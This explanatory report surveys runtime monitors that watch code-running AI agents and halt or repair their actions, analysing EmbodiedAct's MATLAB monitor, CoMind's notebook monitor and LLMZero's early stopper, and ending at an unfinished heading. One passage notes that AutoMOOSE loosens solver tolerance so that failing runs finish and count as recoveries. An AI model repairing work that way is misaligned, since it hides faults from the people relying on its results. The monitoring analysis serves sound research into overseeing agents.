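# Runtime monitors that interrupt code-running AI agents and trigger repair

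## How a monitor interrupts a running agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a piece of code, reads the result and chooses the next action. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the agent as it works and decides whether to raise a warning. Some monitors only keep a record, while others act on the warning and start a repair by stopping the action or sending the agent a message. Researchers have built monitors that start repairs for engineering simulations, machine-learning training runs and everyday programming, most of them in 2025 and 2026.

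### The execute-then-respond loop

Usually, an agent submits a program and reads the output only after the program ends. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early general form of this arrangement, called CodeAct. Other agents of the time typically issued commands as text or in JSON, a structured data format. In CodeAct, every action is Python code. An interpreter runs the code, and the results or error messages become the model's next observation. Python already prints an error report when a program crashes, so the agent can read what went wrong and correct its code over several turns without a purpose-built feedback system.

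On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the strongest model in the comparison, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with code actions and 53.7% with text commands. It also took about two fewer turns per task with code actions. Wang and colleagues credit the control flow of a programming language, because one program with a loop can apply the same tools to every input, whereas text commands need a separate action for each. But putting more work into one action also makes the agent wait longer for its next observation.

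An agent might simulate a machine containing an undamped spring with forward Euler, the simplest numerical method, which computes each new position and speed from the previous ones. For a spring of natural frequency ω and a time step h, this method multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + ω²h²) at every step, although the amplitude of a real undamped spring would stay constant. With ωh = 0.1, the factor is only about 1.005, but if the program computes a thousand steps a minute, the oscillation is about 145 times too large after one minute. After an hour, the error factor has 130 digits. This still fits within ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the program raises no error, exits normally and returns a result. The agent may well notice that the value is absurd, but only after an hour of computation, and the final value alone gives little indication of when the problem began.

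Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, call this pattern the "execute-then-response" loop and say it hides diverging oscillations, among other things. Their system, EmbodiedAct, stops MATLAB simulations in response to a warning. A fixed time limit on each action is a poor substitute, because it would also end a healthy simulation that needs the full hour. The agent could write a check into the simulation, but only if it had foreseen the error.

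### The parts of an interrupt

A design that stops the spring simulation early, and gets something useful out of stopping it, needs five parts:

- An event source, which reports from inside the run. The events may be printed output, error messages, warnings, tool results or measurements such as the displacement of the spring. A program that prints only its final answer gives a monitor almost nothing to work with.
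- A detector, which turns the event stream into a verdict. It can be a fixed rule, a statistical score or a second language model that judges the run. A rule that allows the displacement to reach ten times its starting value would fire after about 460 steps, roughly half a minute into the hour.
- A halt, which ends the running process or holds back the agent's next action.
- A repair, which covers the diagnosis, the change to the code or plan, and the new attempt. Here a better integration method would do. Some repairs begin with a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state.
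- A return of control, which settles what the agent receives when it resumes: the state of its files, an account of what happened and whatever remains of its budget.

Many detectors compare a score with a threshold. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, defines the alarm time as τ̂ = min{t : s_t > θ}, the first step t at which the score s_t exceeds the threshold θ. The score may depend only on events up to step t, since a live monitor has no access to later ones. Dubey sets θ from healthy runs alone, so that a chosen small share of them, the false-alarm budget, would exceed it.

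A monitor also needs a limit on how often it can interrupt a run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) allowed their monitor at most three interventions in a run of up to fifteen actions. Without a cap, a badly tuned detector could keep stopping the agent until the budget ran out.

Engineers were assembling these parts long before language models. A watchdog timer is a countdown that a working program must keep restarting; if the program hangs, the countdown runs out and the timer reboots the machine. Space probes and other embedded systems use these timers because operators cannot reach them or react fast enough. In some two-stage versions, the first expiry sends an interrupt so that the machine can record its state, and the second forces the reset. A basic watchdog detects little more than a failure to restart the countdown. Runtime verification, a field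 named after a 2001 workshop, checks more complex properties. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it as checking a program's behaviour against a specification while the program runs, and raising an alarm if the behaviour violates the specification. Its monitors return true, false or inconclusive, because the execution is still unfinished when they check it. An agent can read a warning and write new code in response, which supervised programs in these two traditions normally do not do.

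### Waiting for the verdict

A blocking monitor makes the agent wait for a verdict before it continues, while an asynchronous monitor runs alongside the agent and delivers its verdict when ready. *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems* (2015) states that, in ordinary software, blocking guarantees timely detection, so a remedy can reach the system while it is still waiting, whereas asynchronous monitoring intrudes less but may detect a violation late.

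*A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges five designs on a spectrum from strict to loose and illustrates each with the rule that a user must log in before making a transaction. In the strictest design, any event freezes the whole system until the monitor has finished its check. A milder one freezes only the component that produced the event. Another lets components run freely up to a checkpoint, where they wait for the monitor to catch up. A fourth blocks only on events that could complete a violation, so a login passes without delay but a transaction waits. In the loosest design, all events go into a buffer, which the monitor reads at its own pace. In the survey's example of this design, the offending component has already made its transaction and moved on to a login by the time the monitor flags it.

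Selective blocking applies fairly directly to agents. Reading a file can proceed unchecked, while a command that deletes files waits for a verdict. An asynchronous monitor suits a long action whose harm builds up slowly. If a detector needs five seconds to judge the spring simulation, only five seconds of an hour-long run are wasted. But a command that erases a database in one second would finish before the same detector could stop it.

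When a monitor gives its verdict is separate from whether it can intervene, so an asynchronous monitor may still be able to kill a process. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, calls a monitor's reaction passive when it has little or no influence on the execution and active when it affects the execution. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) likewise reserves the term "runtime verification" for monitors that only give a verdict, and uses "runtime adaptation" for those that then act on the system.

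A warning message to an agent falls between these categories. It changes the agent's input, but the agent may carry on as before. Vasudev and colleagues tested both rollback and warnings. In a rollback, the system undoes the agent's most recent action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. With a warning, the action goes ahead and the agent receives an extra message that failure is likely.

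Messages are also less useful during long actions, because a model in the execute-then-respond loop reads nothing while its program runs. A warning sent in the first minute of the hour-long spring simulation would go unread until the program finished, unless something else stopped it first.

### Faults with and without a trace

A detector can respond to a failure only if it receives some evidence of it. A crash leaves an error message. An invalid number, such as the "not a number" value that floating-point arithmetic gives for zero divided by zero, shows up in the output or the measurements. An agent stuck in a loop produces a run of similar actions. A plausible wrong answer may leave no trace. Dubey concludes that no detector, however good, can identify a wrong but well-formed number from a record of the agent's steps, and that catching one requires an external reference.

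Bollig states this limit formally. Suppose a system emits a normal signal p at every step, and an error e can occur that the observer cannot see directly. If the error always leads to a different signal r two steps later, the observer can infer the error from r. If the system keeps emitting p forever after the error, the observer can never detect it. If r always follows the error but may take arbitrarily long, the error is detectable, but the delay has no upper bound. The condition for detectability is G(e → F K P e), which means that at every moment (G), if the error occurs, then eventually (F) the observer knows (K) that it occurred in the past (P). A guarantee with a deadline replaces "eventually" with "after D steps" for some fixed D.

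Whether a monitor can detect a fault therefore depends as much on the events it receives as on the fault itself. A monitor that reads only error messages will miss the diverging spring, but one that receives the displacement can easily detect it. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2012), a lecture on server failures, uses a memory leak as an example. The leak itself may go unnoticed, but a monitor can measure the free memory shrinking over time. Likewise, a monitor can detect a wrong total in an agent's report once it has the underlying figures and can add them up again.

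Some properties cannot be checked until the run is over. Cassar and colleagues note that certain checks need the complete record of an execution and may have to go back and forth through it. Checking whether a finished report answers its intended question is probably one of these. For such faults, interrupting the agent has little advantage over reading the output at the end.

### Measuring warnings and their effects

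The table groups runs by whether the warning was right and whether the run succeeded after it, using what would have happened without intervention as the reference.

| Without intervention, the run would | No warning in time | Warning, then success | Warning, then failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail | missed failure | recovery | failure caught but not repaired |
| succeed | correct silence | false alarm without lasting harm | false alarm with disruption |

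False alarms are best counted per run. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies alarms raised while a language model is writing a response, counts a healthy response as a false alarm if the alarm fires anywhere in it. Under this rule, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of its checks, independently each time, will raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of healthy runs with fifty checks. Requiring several flags in a row before the alarm sounds lowers that figure but delays the warning.

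Vasudev and colleagues measure the effect of intervention by running the same tasks with and without the monitor. The recovery rate is the share of runs failing without intervention that succeed with it, and the disruption rate is the share of runs succeeding without intervention that fail with it. Suppose an agent alone fails 40 of 100 tasks. If the monitor warns on 30 of those and 12 then succeed, the recovery rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If it also warns on 9 of the 60 runs that would have succeeded and 6 of them then fail, the disruption rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The net gain is six tasks, but more disruption could easily turn it into a loss. Vasudev and colleagues use the two rates to derive how often an agent must fail before intervention helps overall. Salfner had similarly warned that frequent wrong predictions can reduce the availability of servers.

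The comparison can't separate the effect of the repair from luck, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a second attempt may succeed without the repair. A resampling control, in which the agent tries again without advice, shows how much of the recovery rate comes from luck.

Two further measures are detection delay, the time from the start of the fault to the warning, and lead time, the time from the warning to the point where the run would have failed. In the spring example the delay is about half a minute and the lead time about fifty-nine and a half minutes. Papers use these terms differently, so published figures need careful reading. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* defines "lead" as the position of the alarm minus the position where the failure begins, so an early warning has a negative value. It still counts an alarm that comes after the failure has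 begun as a detection, so a high detection rate can come with very little advance notice. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of failure warnings for agents, found that alerts from its comparison methods arrived just before the run ended.

Lead time can also make a monitor look better than it is, because it covers only the failures that the monitor caught. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy training runs of language models, with thresholds that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. Excluding a rule based on the same quantity that defined 38 of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of the failed runs, with a median lead time of 60% of the run's budget. Averaged over all the failed runs, it saved only 20% of the budget, because it saved nothing on the failures it missed. The study also measured how much of its budget a healthy run loses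 to a false alarm, and the run loses far more when the alarm comes near the start than near the end.

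## EmbodiedAct: stopping MATLAB simulations on a warning

EmbodiedAct connects a language model to MATLAB, a commercial program for numerical computing, and to Simulink, MATLAB's graphical environment for building and simulating systems as connected blocks. A connection that stays open throughout the run sends measurements out of the simulation and can send a stop signal back. Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University presented the system at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their tests, it scored well above an agent that receives results only after a run finishes. It is much less clear how much of that gain comes from stopping runs early.

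### Four modules

EmbodiedAct divides the work among four modules. Each has its own prompt, and one language model runs all four.

The planner turns the user's goal into a set of constraints and a plan. For a controller, one constraint might be that the system overshoots its target by less than 10%. Each constraint is a function c_i(s) that equals 1 if the simulation state s satisfies it and 0 if not. The agent succeeds when every constraint equals 1 at the end. The plan consists of broad sub-tasks, such as modelling, simulation and validation, each divided into steps. The planner's prompt requires MATLAB's ready-made solvers, such as ode45 for differential equations, and forbids hand-written numerical methods. This rule alone would probably have prevented the forward Euler error in the spring example.

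The code generator translates each step into MATLAB code or into changes to a Simulink diagram, where it has to place the blocks and connect the right outputs to the right inputs. It is also prompted to print intermediate values, which the monitor can read.

The perception module, which is the runtime monitor, reads the event stream while the program runs and classifies the situation. The reflective module, an LLM judge, compares the outcome with the constraints.

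### One action from request to repair

Suppose the code generator has written a script that simulates a motor controller. The agent sends MATLAB a request to run it over a WebSocket, a network connection on which both sides can send messages at any time. The server on the MATLAB side acknowledges the request immediately, then sends a message that the run has started. A tracker on the MATLAB side keeps sending updates during the run, whereas in the execute-then-respond loop the agent would receive nothing more until the end. Each update includes the identifier of its run, so several runs can share one connection.

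Zhang and colleagues write the observation at time t as

o_t = {v_stdout, v_stderr, Ψ_sys, Ω_sim}.

The first two terms are the program's printed output and error messages. Ψ_sys stands for system events such as warnings, and Ω_sim stands for simulation trajectories, which track quantities such as velocity or voltage over time.

From the observation and the current action a_t, the perception module M_perc computes a verdict:

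z_t = M_perc(a_t, o_t) ∈ {Normal, Warning, Error}.

An Error verdict means a fatal fault, and a Warning verdict means a risk from which the agent can still recover. The module looks for infinite or "not a number" values, algebraic loops (in which a block's output depends on itself at the same instant), and stiffness warnings, which indicate that a solver may need extremely small time steps. A violated constraint can also trigger a repair. While the verdict is Normal, the module records intermediate results and the best parameters so far, because a long simulation may produce its best result before it ends.

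After a Warning or an Error, the agent can send a stop signal, a_stop, without waiting for the program to crash. The repair step then computes a new action from the old action and the observation:

a′_t = Repair(a_t, o_t).

For the diverging spring, a_t would be the forward Euler script, o_t would contain the growing displacement, and a′_t might be a script that uses ode45 instead.

The monitor runs asynchronously, so the simulation continues while the perception module evaluates it. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a language model produces the verdict, so the detection delay includes at least one model call. They do not report the length of this delay.

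If no warning comes, a run that has not finished within a default limit of 600 seconds enters a failed state, and the agent can begin a recovery. Users can change the limit, and would have to raise it for a healthy simulation that needs an hour. To keep partial results, the software marks a run as complete with a warning after three consecutive messages it cannot decode, so a "complete" simulation may not have reached its end.

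### Fast repairs and slow re-planning

The repair step is part of a fast loop that Zhang and colleagues call the Hot-Fix Loop. This loop changes the current action but not the plan. A hot fix may correct a mismatch between the dimensions of two matrices or try another value for a parameter.

In a slower loop, the reflective module first collects the constraints that the outcome fails to meet, Δ = {c_j : c_j(s_t) = 0}, and returns any it finds to the planner with an explanation. If the method is sound but the overshoot is 15% instead of 10%, the agent adjusts the parameters within the current sub-task. If the type of controller cannot stabilise the system, the planner chooses a different type and writes a new plan.

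Zhang and colleagues illustrate both loops with a controller for magnetic levitation, which uses a magnet to hold an object in place. The controller had to settle within five seconds, overshoot by less than 20%, leave no permanent error and keep two safety margins against instability. The agent first tried a controller that reacts only to the current error, but the reflective module found that a permanent error remained. The planner then switched to a PID controller, which also reacts to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. It also split the magnet model into three connected blocks so that the perception module could read two signals hidden inside the original single block. After one more parameter adjustment, the design met all five requirements.

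Splitting the block is a good example of an agent improving its own event source. The case study treats the final adjustment as part of the fast loop, but the general description assigns such adjustments to the reflective module, so the two loops are less clearly separated than the system diagram suggests. The case study does not describe the agent halting a simulation midway.

### How the stop reaches the running program

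A stop signal helps only if the running program can receive it. The protocol Zhang and colleagues specify has sixteen message types, none of which is a stop message. Their formal list of actions does include a stop command, so the system may send that command as an ordinary request.

The public code in thu-coai's *EmbodiedAct* repository adds a high-priority interrupt message and two message types for live measurements and events. The code generator inserts calls to `ea_probe` into the program, typically once per loop step. Each call sends the current value of a signal to the agent and returns "true" if an interrupt has arrived. The program must then exit the loop itself. In Simulink, the same probe sits in a block of the diagram, and the software halts the simulation by setting its command to "stop".

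This arrangement is probably due to MATLAB itself. According to the MathWorks documentation page *Stop Execution*, pressing Ctrl+C does not always stop a program that runs for a long time or calls a long-running built-in function. The recommended workaround is to add a command such as `pause` inside large loops so that MATLAB can respond. A program with a probe in every step can stop within about one step of receiving the signal, but if it spends ten minutes inside a single built-in function, it may not respond until that function finishes.

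This is hard to combine with the planner's preference for ready-made solvers, because probes are easiest to put in a hand-written loop. With ode45, a probe can go in the user-supplied function that the solver repeatedly calls. The linear optimisation solver linprog takes matrices instead of a function, so it has no such place for a probe.

The repository also contains a faster detector than the one in the paper. Before the run, the planner writes a short specification that names a few signals to watch, with their healthy trends and permitted ranges. Simple rules then check every incoming sample for invalid numbers, out-of-range values and wrong trends, with the language model as a fallback. This detector depends on the planner anticipating which signals matter. If the planner leaves out the displacement of the spring, the rules will miss the fault, and if it sets the permitted range too narrowly,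 they will stop healthy runs.

After a stop, the repository version passes the partial record of the run to the reflective module, which chooses between a local adjustment and a new plan. In the paper, a stop leads directly to a hot fix. The live stream is also off unless a user switches it on. thu-coai did not release the benchmark and evaluation code, so readers cannot tell from the repository which kind of stop the published tests used, if any.

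Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, put the stop check in the simulation engine instead of the agent's code. Their software lets a general-purpose agent read, change or stop a running simulation of soil, which the engine models as thousands of separate particles. In PFC, a commercial engine, a function runs once per simulation cycle to check for a stop request and ends the task if it finds one. No cycles run while a script is building the model, so the same check also runs at every engine command. In YADE, an open-source engine, an error raised inside a cycle would crash the whole program, so the check pauses the simulation at the end of the current step and then ends the task.

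A script can accidentally remove these checks, for example by resetting the engine, so the software reinstalls them before each engine command in PFC and before each run in YADE. The stop then works whether or not the agent included a probe. The simulation stays in memory at the step where it stopped, so the agent can inspect it before changing the script. Han and colleagues note that their design suits engines that advance in many short steps, because the simulation often reaches a point where it can safely pause.

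### Results on engineering and science problems

Zhang and colleagues tested EmbodiedAct on two benchmarks. EngDesign contains practical design tasks from nine fields, including control systems, structural engineering and robotics. The researchers excluded nine tasks that require closed-source simulation software, leaving 92. Of these, the 45 "core" tasks need MATLAB, and the "extended" set is all 92. Scores reflect design quality, so an imperfect design can earn partial credit. SciBench-107 has 107 university-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with a single correct answer.

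The main baseline, CodeAct, used the same language models, could call the same MATLAB functions through Python, and had the same limit of five turns per problem, but it received output only after a program ended. A second baseline answered without running any code. The results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were as follows.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | CodeAct | EmbodiedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngDesign core, average score | 48.0 | 55.4 | 70.6 |
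| EngDesign extended, average score | 51.9 | 49.4 | 65.4 |
| SciBench-107, % correct | 44.9 | 49.5 | 54.2 |

All eight models that Zhang and colleagues tried scored higher on EngDesign's core tasks with EmbodiedAct than with CodeAct, by between 1.9 and 15.3 points. The gains vary widely between fields. With GPT-5.2, the score rose from 50.3 to 68.6 in control systems and from 65 to 100 in path planning. It rose by only two points in structural engineering and did not change in signal processing, robotics or antenna design. If the trajectories help, one would expect a large gain in control systems, because the quality of a controller depends on how the system behaves over time.

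The evidence from SciBench-107 is weaker. The paper's text says GPT-5.2's accuracy was 34.58% with CodeAct and 48.60% with EmbodiedAct, a gain of 14 points. The results table lists 49.53% and 54.21% instead, and the table for the ablation (a test with parts of the system removed) agrees with it. This report uses the tables' figures, by which CodeAct solved 53 problems and EmbodiedAct 58. Even if EmbodiedAct solved every problem CodeAct did plus five more, which is the most favourable case, a two-sided sign test would give p ≈ 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance.

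Other models had mixed results on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 44.9% with CodeAct to 60.7% with EmbodiedAct, but both Qwen models, which have openly available weights, did worse with EmbodiedAct. The larger fell from 55.1% to 52.3% and the smaller from 32.7% to 26.2%. This may be because small models have trouble following four different sets of instructions, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

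SciBench-107 is also a poor test of a runtime monitor. Zhang and colleagues classify 52 of the 107 problems as needing only the direct application of a formula, and just 14 as solving a differential equation from a starting value. A program that evaluates a formula finishes almost at once, so the monitor has nothing to interrupt. Some of the reference answers are also wrong. One problem gives two events with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and lists 0.9 as the probability that both occur, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues identified three such problems and kept them in the set.

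Zhang and colleagues also measured how much scores varied across three independent runs of the extended EngDesign tasks. With EmbodiedAct, the best and worst scores were within 20 points of each other on 81.5% of the tasks, compared with 73.9% for direct answers and 63.0% for CodeAct. A task that scores zero three times also counts as stable by this measure. But the baselines had many tasks on which one run scored close to zero and another did much better, while EmbodiedAct had hardly any. Greater consistency is useful to an engineer who can make only one attempt. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the monitor and the hot fixes, although extra computation could have a similar effect.

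In a separate comparison of token use, EmbodiedAct used about 1.12 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 10.6 times as many as direct answering and 1.7 times as many as CodeAct. The code generator accounted for 58% of the tokens, the perception module for 18%, and the planner and the reflective module for 12% each. The perception module's input token count is exactly 1.5 times the planner's, so the breakdown may be partly an estimate.

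The comparison of token use is hard to connect with the main results. EmbodiedAct scored 61.6 in it, direct answers 53.3 and CodeAct 44.0, but none of the eight models in the main table has this combination of scores. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model and describe the tasks only as multi-step reasoning problems. Still, the token counts show that an equal number of turns did not mean equal computation. A fairer test would have let CodeAct use as many tokens as EmbodiedAct, perhaps on several independent attempts.

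### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues removed the perception module, the reflective module or both, and repeated the tests with two models. The table compares these versions with the full system and with CodeAct.

| Version | EngDesign core, GPT-5.2 | EngDesign core, GPT-5-mini | SciBench-107, GPT-5.2 | SciBench-107, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EmbodiedAct | 70.6 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 49.5 |
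| Without reflective module | 65.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| Without perception module | 56.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 46.5 |
| Without either | 51.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 |
| CodeAct | 55.4 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 48.6 |

On the core tasks with GPT-5.2, removing the perception module lowered EmbodiedAct's score by 14.1 points, and removing the reflective module lowered it by 5.6. Without perception, EmbodiedAct did about as well as CodeAct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that watching the execution matters more than reflecting on the result, and that EmbodiedAct's advantage over CodeAct comes from perception rather than better access to MATLAB's tools.

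The ablation measures the combined effect of several features, because removing the perception module also switched off the Hot-Fix Loop. The agent lost the live stream, the ability to stop a run, the quick repair of ordinary programming errors, the tuning of parameters and the record of the best intermediate results. Any of these could be responsible for the 14.1 points. Quick repair of ordinary errors is a strong candidate, since it helps even when a program crashes in its first second.

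There is also reason to doubt that stopping early could have raised the scores very much, because it mainly saves time, and both agents had a limit on turns, not on total time. Cutting short a failing simulation would not by itself have given the agent another attempt. It could have helped if the run would otherwise have reached the 600-second timeout, or if hot fixes did not count towards the five turns, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they counted. The live stream may well have raised the scores in another way, by showing the agent how a system behaved and not just its final state. But a complete record of the trajectory, delivered after the run, would contain the same information.

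A better experiment would keep the detector and the repair step but hold back every warning until the simulation had ended. Comparing this version with the full system would show how much the interrupt affects the score and the computing time. A resampling control would also be useful.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the monitor interrupted a run, its false-alarm and missed-failure rates, or the delay between a warning and the actual stop. Readers therefore cannot calculate a recovery rate or a disruption rate for EmbodiedAct, or tell whether interrupts were common or rare in the tests.

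None of the nine self-correction cases that Zhang and colleagues present shows the agent halting a simulation midway. The two successful cases of runtime recovery both begin with an error message from a script that had already failed. In one, MATLAB reported that the number of inputs did not match the number of outputs. In the other, the script called a function it had not defined. The agent corrected both scripts and found the right answers, but CodeAct would have received the same messages and could have made the same corrections.

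A case from Han and colleagues shows that an agent with live access to a simulation may not use it. They asked an agent to calibrate a simulation of dense sand against a laboratory test in which a sample is squeezed from above while walls press on its sides with constant pressure. In the first simulation, the side walls reached a speed limit in the agent's script when the sample had shortened by only 1%. The side pressure then climbed to six times its target. The agent could have read the pressure at any moment and stopped the run, but it only checked whether the task had finished. It discovered the problem after the simulation returned a strength five times too high.

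The agent then handled the fault well. It found the cause in the recorded pressures rather than blaming the properties of the sand, declared the run invalid and raised the speed limit. Han and colleagues report that neither of their two main calibration sessions included a reading from a running simulation. The agent took such readings only in a later session, when a person asked for information that the script did not record. EmbodiedAct has an advantage here in principle, because its perception module monitors every run without the agent having to remember to check.

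### Repairs that leave the result wrong

A repair can still go wrong after the monitor has found a fault. Zhang and colleagues include one such case among their limitations, in which the agent had to find the ratio of two speeds in a collision. Its first two scripts failed because they used undefined variables. The third ran without errors and returned 1 + √2, or about 2.41, but the correct answer was the square of this number, about 5.83. The agent had returned the wrong quantity, but the perception module had no further error to detect.

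In another case, repairs made the program worse. The agent was computing the maximum height of a rocket in air of varying density, and its first script ran but gave an unstable result. The second script left out the keyword that ends a function, and the third used an undefined variable. The intermediate values recorded in the first run were of no use once the later scripts could not run.

Both kinds of failure also occur in other simulation systems. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a study of agents that set up physics simulations, lists them among four recurring problems. A language model's correction can disrupt parts of the input that already worked, and setup errors can go unnoticed even when the simulation completes.

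Smaller repairs reduce the first risk. *AutoFOAM* (Neelan and Seshaditya, 2026) describes an agent for OpenFOAM, an open-source program that simulates fluid flow. If the numbers diverge, the agent reads the solver's log and chooses new parameters. If an error message names a particular configuration file, the agent changes only that file and does not rebuild the grid on which the program computes the flow.

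This does little about errors that don't stop a run from finishing. All 110 of AutoFOAM's test cases ran without a fatal error, but Neelan and Seshaditya warn that a numerically stable simulation can still be physically wrong. For example, if the agent estimates the speed of the incoming air badly, the solver may converge smoothly to an incorrect value for the drag on an object. Their scoring system rewards convergence and conservation of mass, but does not compare the result with experiments or published data.

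Some repairs may hide a problem. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) presents an agent for simulating how a material's internal structure changes. After a simulation exits with an error, the agent uses a diagnosis prompt that pairs types of failure with standard corrections. If the time step was too large, the agent sensibly halves the maximum step, but if the solver failed to converge, it loosens the tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The simulation may then finish because the solver accepts a less accurate solution, and a monitor that checks only for errors would count this as a recovery. The prompt does require a person's approval when the model's stated confidence is below 0.7.

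EmbodiedAct's reflective module is meant to catch wrong answers that produce no error, and it sometimes does. In one problem, the agent had to calculate how fast a juggler must throw four balls if each cycle takes 0.9 seconds. It first assumed that a ball stays in the air for four cycles and got 17.7 metres per second. The module marked this answer as suspicious, and on the second attempt the agent used three cycles and got the correct answer, 13.2. Another problem was to find the time after which a vibrating spring stays within a certain distance of its resting position. The agent first reported a time when the spring was within that distance but later moved outside it again. After feedback from the module, the agent searched a grid of about 200,000 points and found the right time.

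Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the reflective module marks a correct answer as suspicious. Its judgement is also hard to assess when the benchmark's answer is doubtful. When asked for the air pressure at an altitude of 11 kilometres, the agent calculated 0.27 atmospheres, and it gave the same answer after the reflective module triggered a second attempt. The benchmark's answer was 0.72, so the case counts as a failure. In the standard model of the atmosphere, the pressure at that altitude is about 0.22 atmospheres.

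## Stopping machine-learning training runs early

Training a machine-learning model is well suited to interruption. A training program improves the model in many small steps and normally prints the loss, a number that measures the model's error on the training data, at regular intervals. This output usually gives a monitor a useful event stream without the probes that EmbodiedAct needs inside a simulation. The loss curve tends to fall steeply at first and then flatten. If the loss climbs steadily or becomes an invalid number, a monitor can often detect the problem long before the run ends.

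Runs can also be long and expensive. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 405-billion-parameter language model that took 54 days to train on 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training. Agents usually train much smaller models, but they start many runs and, according to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, let every run finish. A human researcher would stop a poor run after seeing the beginning of the training curve.

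Stopping a broken run early is right because it will never produce a useful model. Stopping a healthy run can also make sense if it is unlikely to beat the best result so far, but its final performance then remains unknown.

### CoMind's execution monitor

*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that enters Kaggle competitions, in which contestants try to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The coding agents work in a Jupyter notebook, a document made of blocks of code, or cells, that run one at a time and share the same memory, so an agent can load the data in one cell and train a model in the next. A separate language model monitors each cell while it runs.

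The monitor's prompt contains the code, its goal, the output so far, and the time elapsed and remaining. The monitor must check whether the loss is exploding, invalid or falling normally, whether there are error messages, whether the output suggests normal progress, and whether the code can finish in time. It must answer CONTINUE or STOP and explain its choice. An instruction in capital letters forbids it from suggesting bug fixes. Li and colleagues give no reason for this rule, but the coding agent is probably better placed to choose a repair because it has access to the whole notebook and the plan behind it.

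The question about time catches runs that look healthy but will exceed the time limit. In the main tests, CoMind had one GPU and 24 hours per competition, with a limit of five hours on any single execution. If a training run has completed 5% of its work after 24 minutes, it needs eight hours in total and will not finish. A fixed rule could do the same arithmetic, but it would have to be written to handle each script's format for reporting progress. A language model can usually infer the format from the printed output.

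After a stop, the notebook session stays open, so the agent can write a new cell without reloading the data. However, whatever the stopped cell changed also stays in memory, which may include a half-trained model that the next cell could continue training by mistake. The published prompt for the agent's next step includes the running time, a shortened output and a statement that the execution "completed successfully". This wording does not fit a stopped cell, and it is unclear from the prompt whether the agent ever receives the monitor's explanation.

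CoMind won medals in 36% of 75 past competitions and, on average, ranked above 92.6% of human competitors in eight live ones. These results don't show how much the monitor helped, because in their ablation Li and colleagues removed CoMind's access to other contestants' code and discussions but kept the monitor.

The same experiments had a stricter limit of one hour per execution, which was too short for some of CoMind's plans. In two competitions that involved converting one text sequence into another, the agents tried to fine-tune large language models, and the runs often failed to finish. A monitor can reduce the time lost on such a plan, but the coding agent still has to choose a smaller model.

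### LLMZero's check every 15 minutes

LLMZero, a system from Amazon, also stops healthy runs. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes using the system to search for good settings for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a language model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An agent called the proposer analyzes the results of earlier runs, picks a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and continues training from it with new settings. Repeating this produces a tree of runs, and the best path through it becomes the training recipe.

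Every 15 minutes, a second language model, the early stopper, receives plots that compare the current run with the best completed recipe. It predicts whether the run is likely to overtake that recipe and outputs CONTINUE or STOP with an explanation. Across four tasks, the early stopper ended 62.1% of runs early. Fang and colleagues estimate that this cut GPU use by 40 to 60% compared with finishing every run.

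The plots are easy to misread. For example, "clip ratio" can mean a limit on how far one update may change the model, or the share of answers cut off at the maximum length. Fang and colleagues found that language models often confuse the two, so they added written descriptions of twelve metrics to the prompts. In a separate test with a smaller model, they hid every metric except the reward from both the proposer and the early stopper, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. The additional metrics help the system, but the drop could come from worse stopping, worse proposals, or both.

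A stop also affects where the search goes next. LLMZero gives each branch c of the tree a value:

Q(c) = (v_val / v_total) · f(s̄) − 0.5 · max(0, v_fail − 2) / v_total − 0.3 · v_early / v_total.

Here v_total is the number of visits to the branch, v_val the number that produced a valid score, v_fail the number that failed and v_early the number that the early stopper ended. The term f(s̄) is the branch's average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If two of four visits end in early stops, the branch's value falls by 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15. The search balances that value against how rarely it has tried the branch. A mistaken stop can therefore do more harm than losing one run, because it also makes the search less likely to return to a good branch.

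To repair a run, LLMZero restores the model's weights from the checkpoint, resets the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past updates, and changes the training settings. In a music-theory task, one set of cautious settings lowered the validation score, measured on questions excluded from training, from 70.0% to 67.2%. The proposer concluded that the settings were holding back useful updates and loosened five of them together, and the score then rose to 83.0%.

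A different component, the error analyser, handles crashes. When a larger model ran out of GPU memory before its first training step, the analyser increased the share of memory available for generating answers from 40% to 60% and split the model across two GPUs, among other changes. With the repaired configuration, the model eventually scored 83.6% on the music-theory test.

### Would any of the stopped runs have won?

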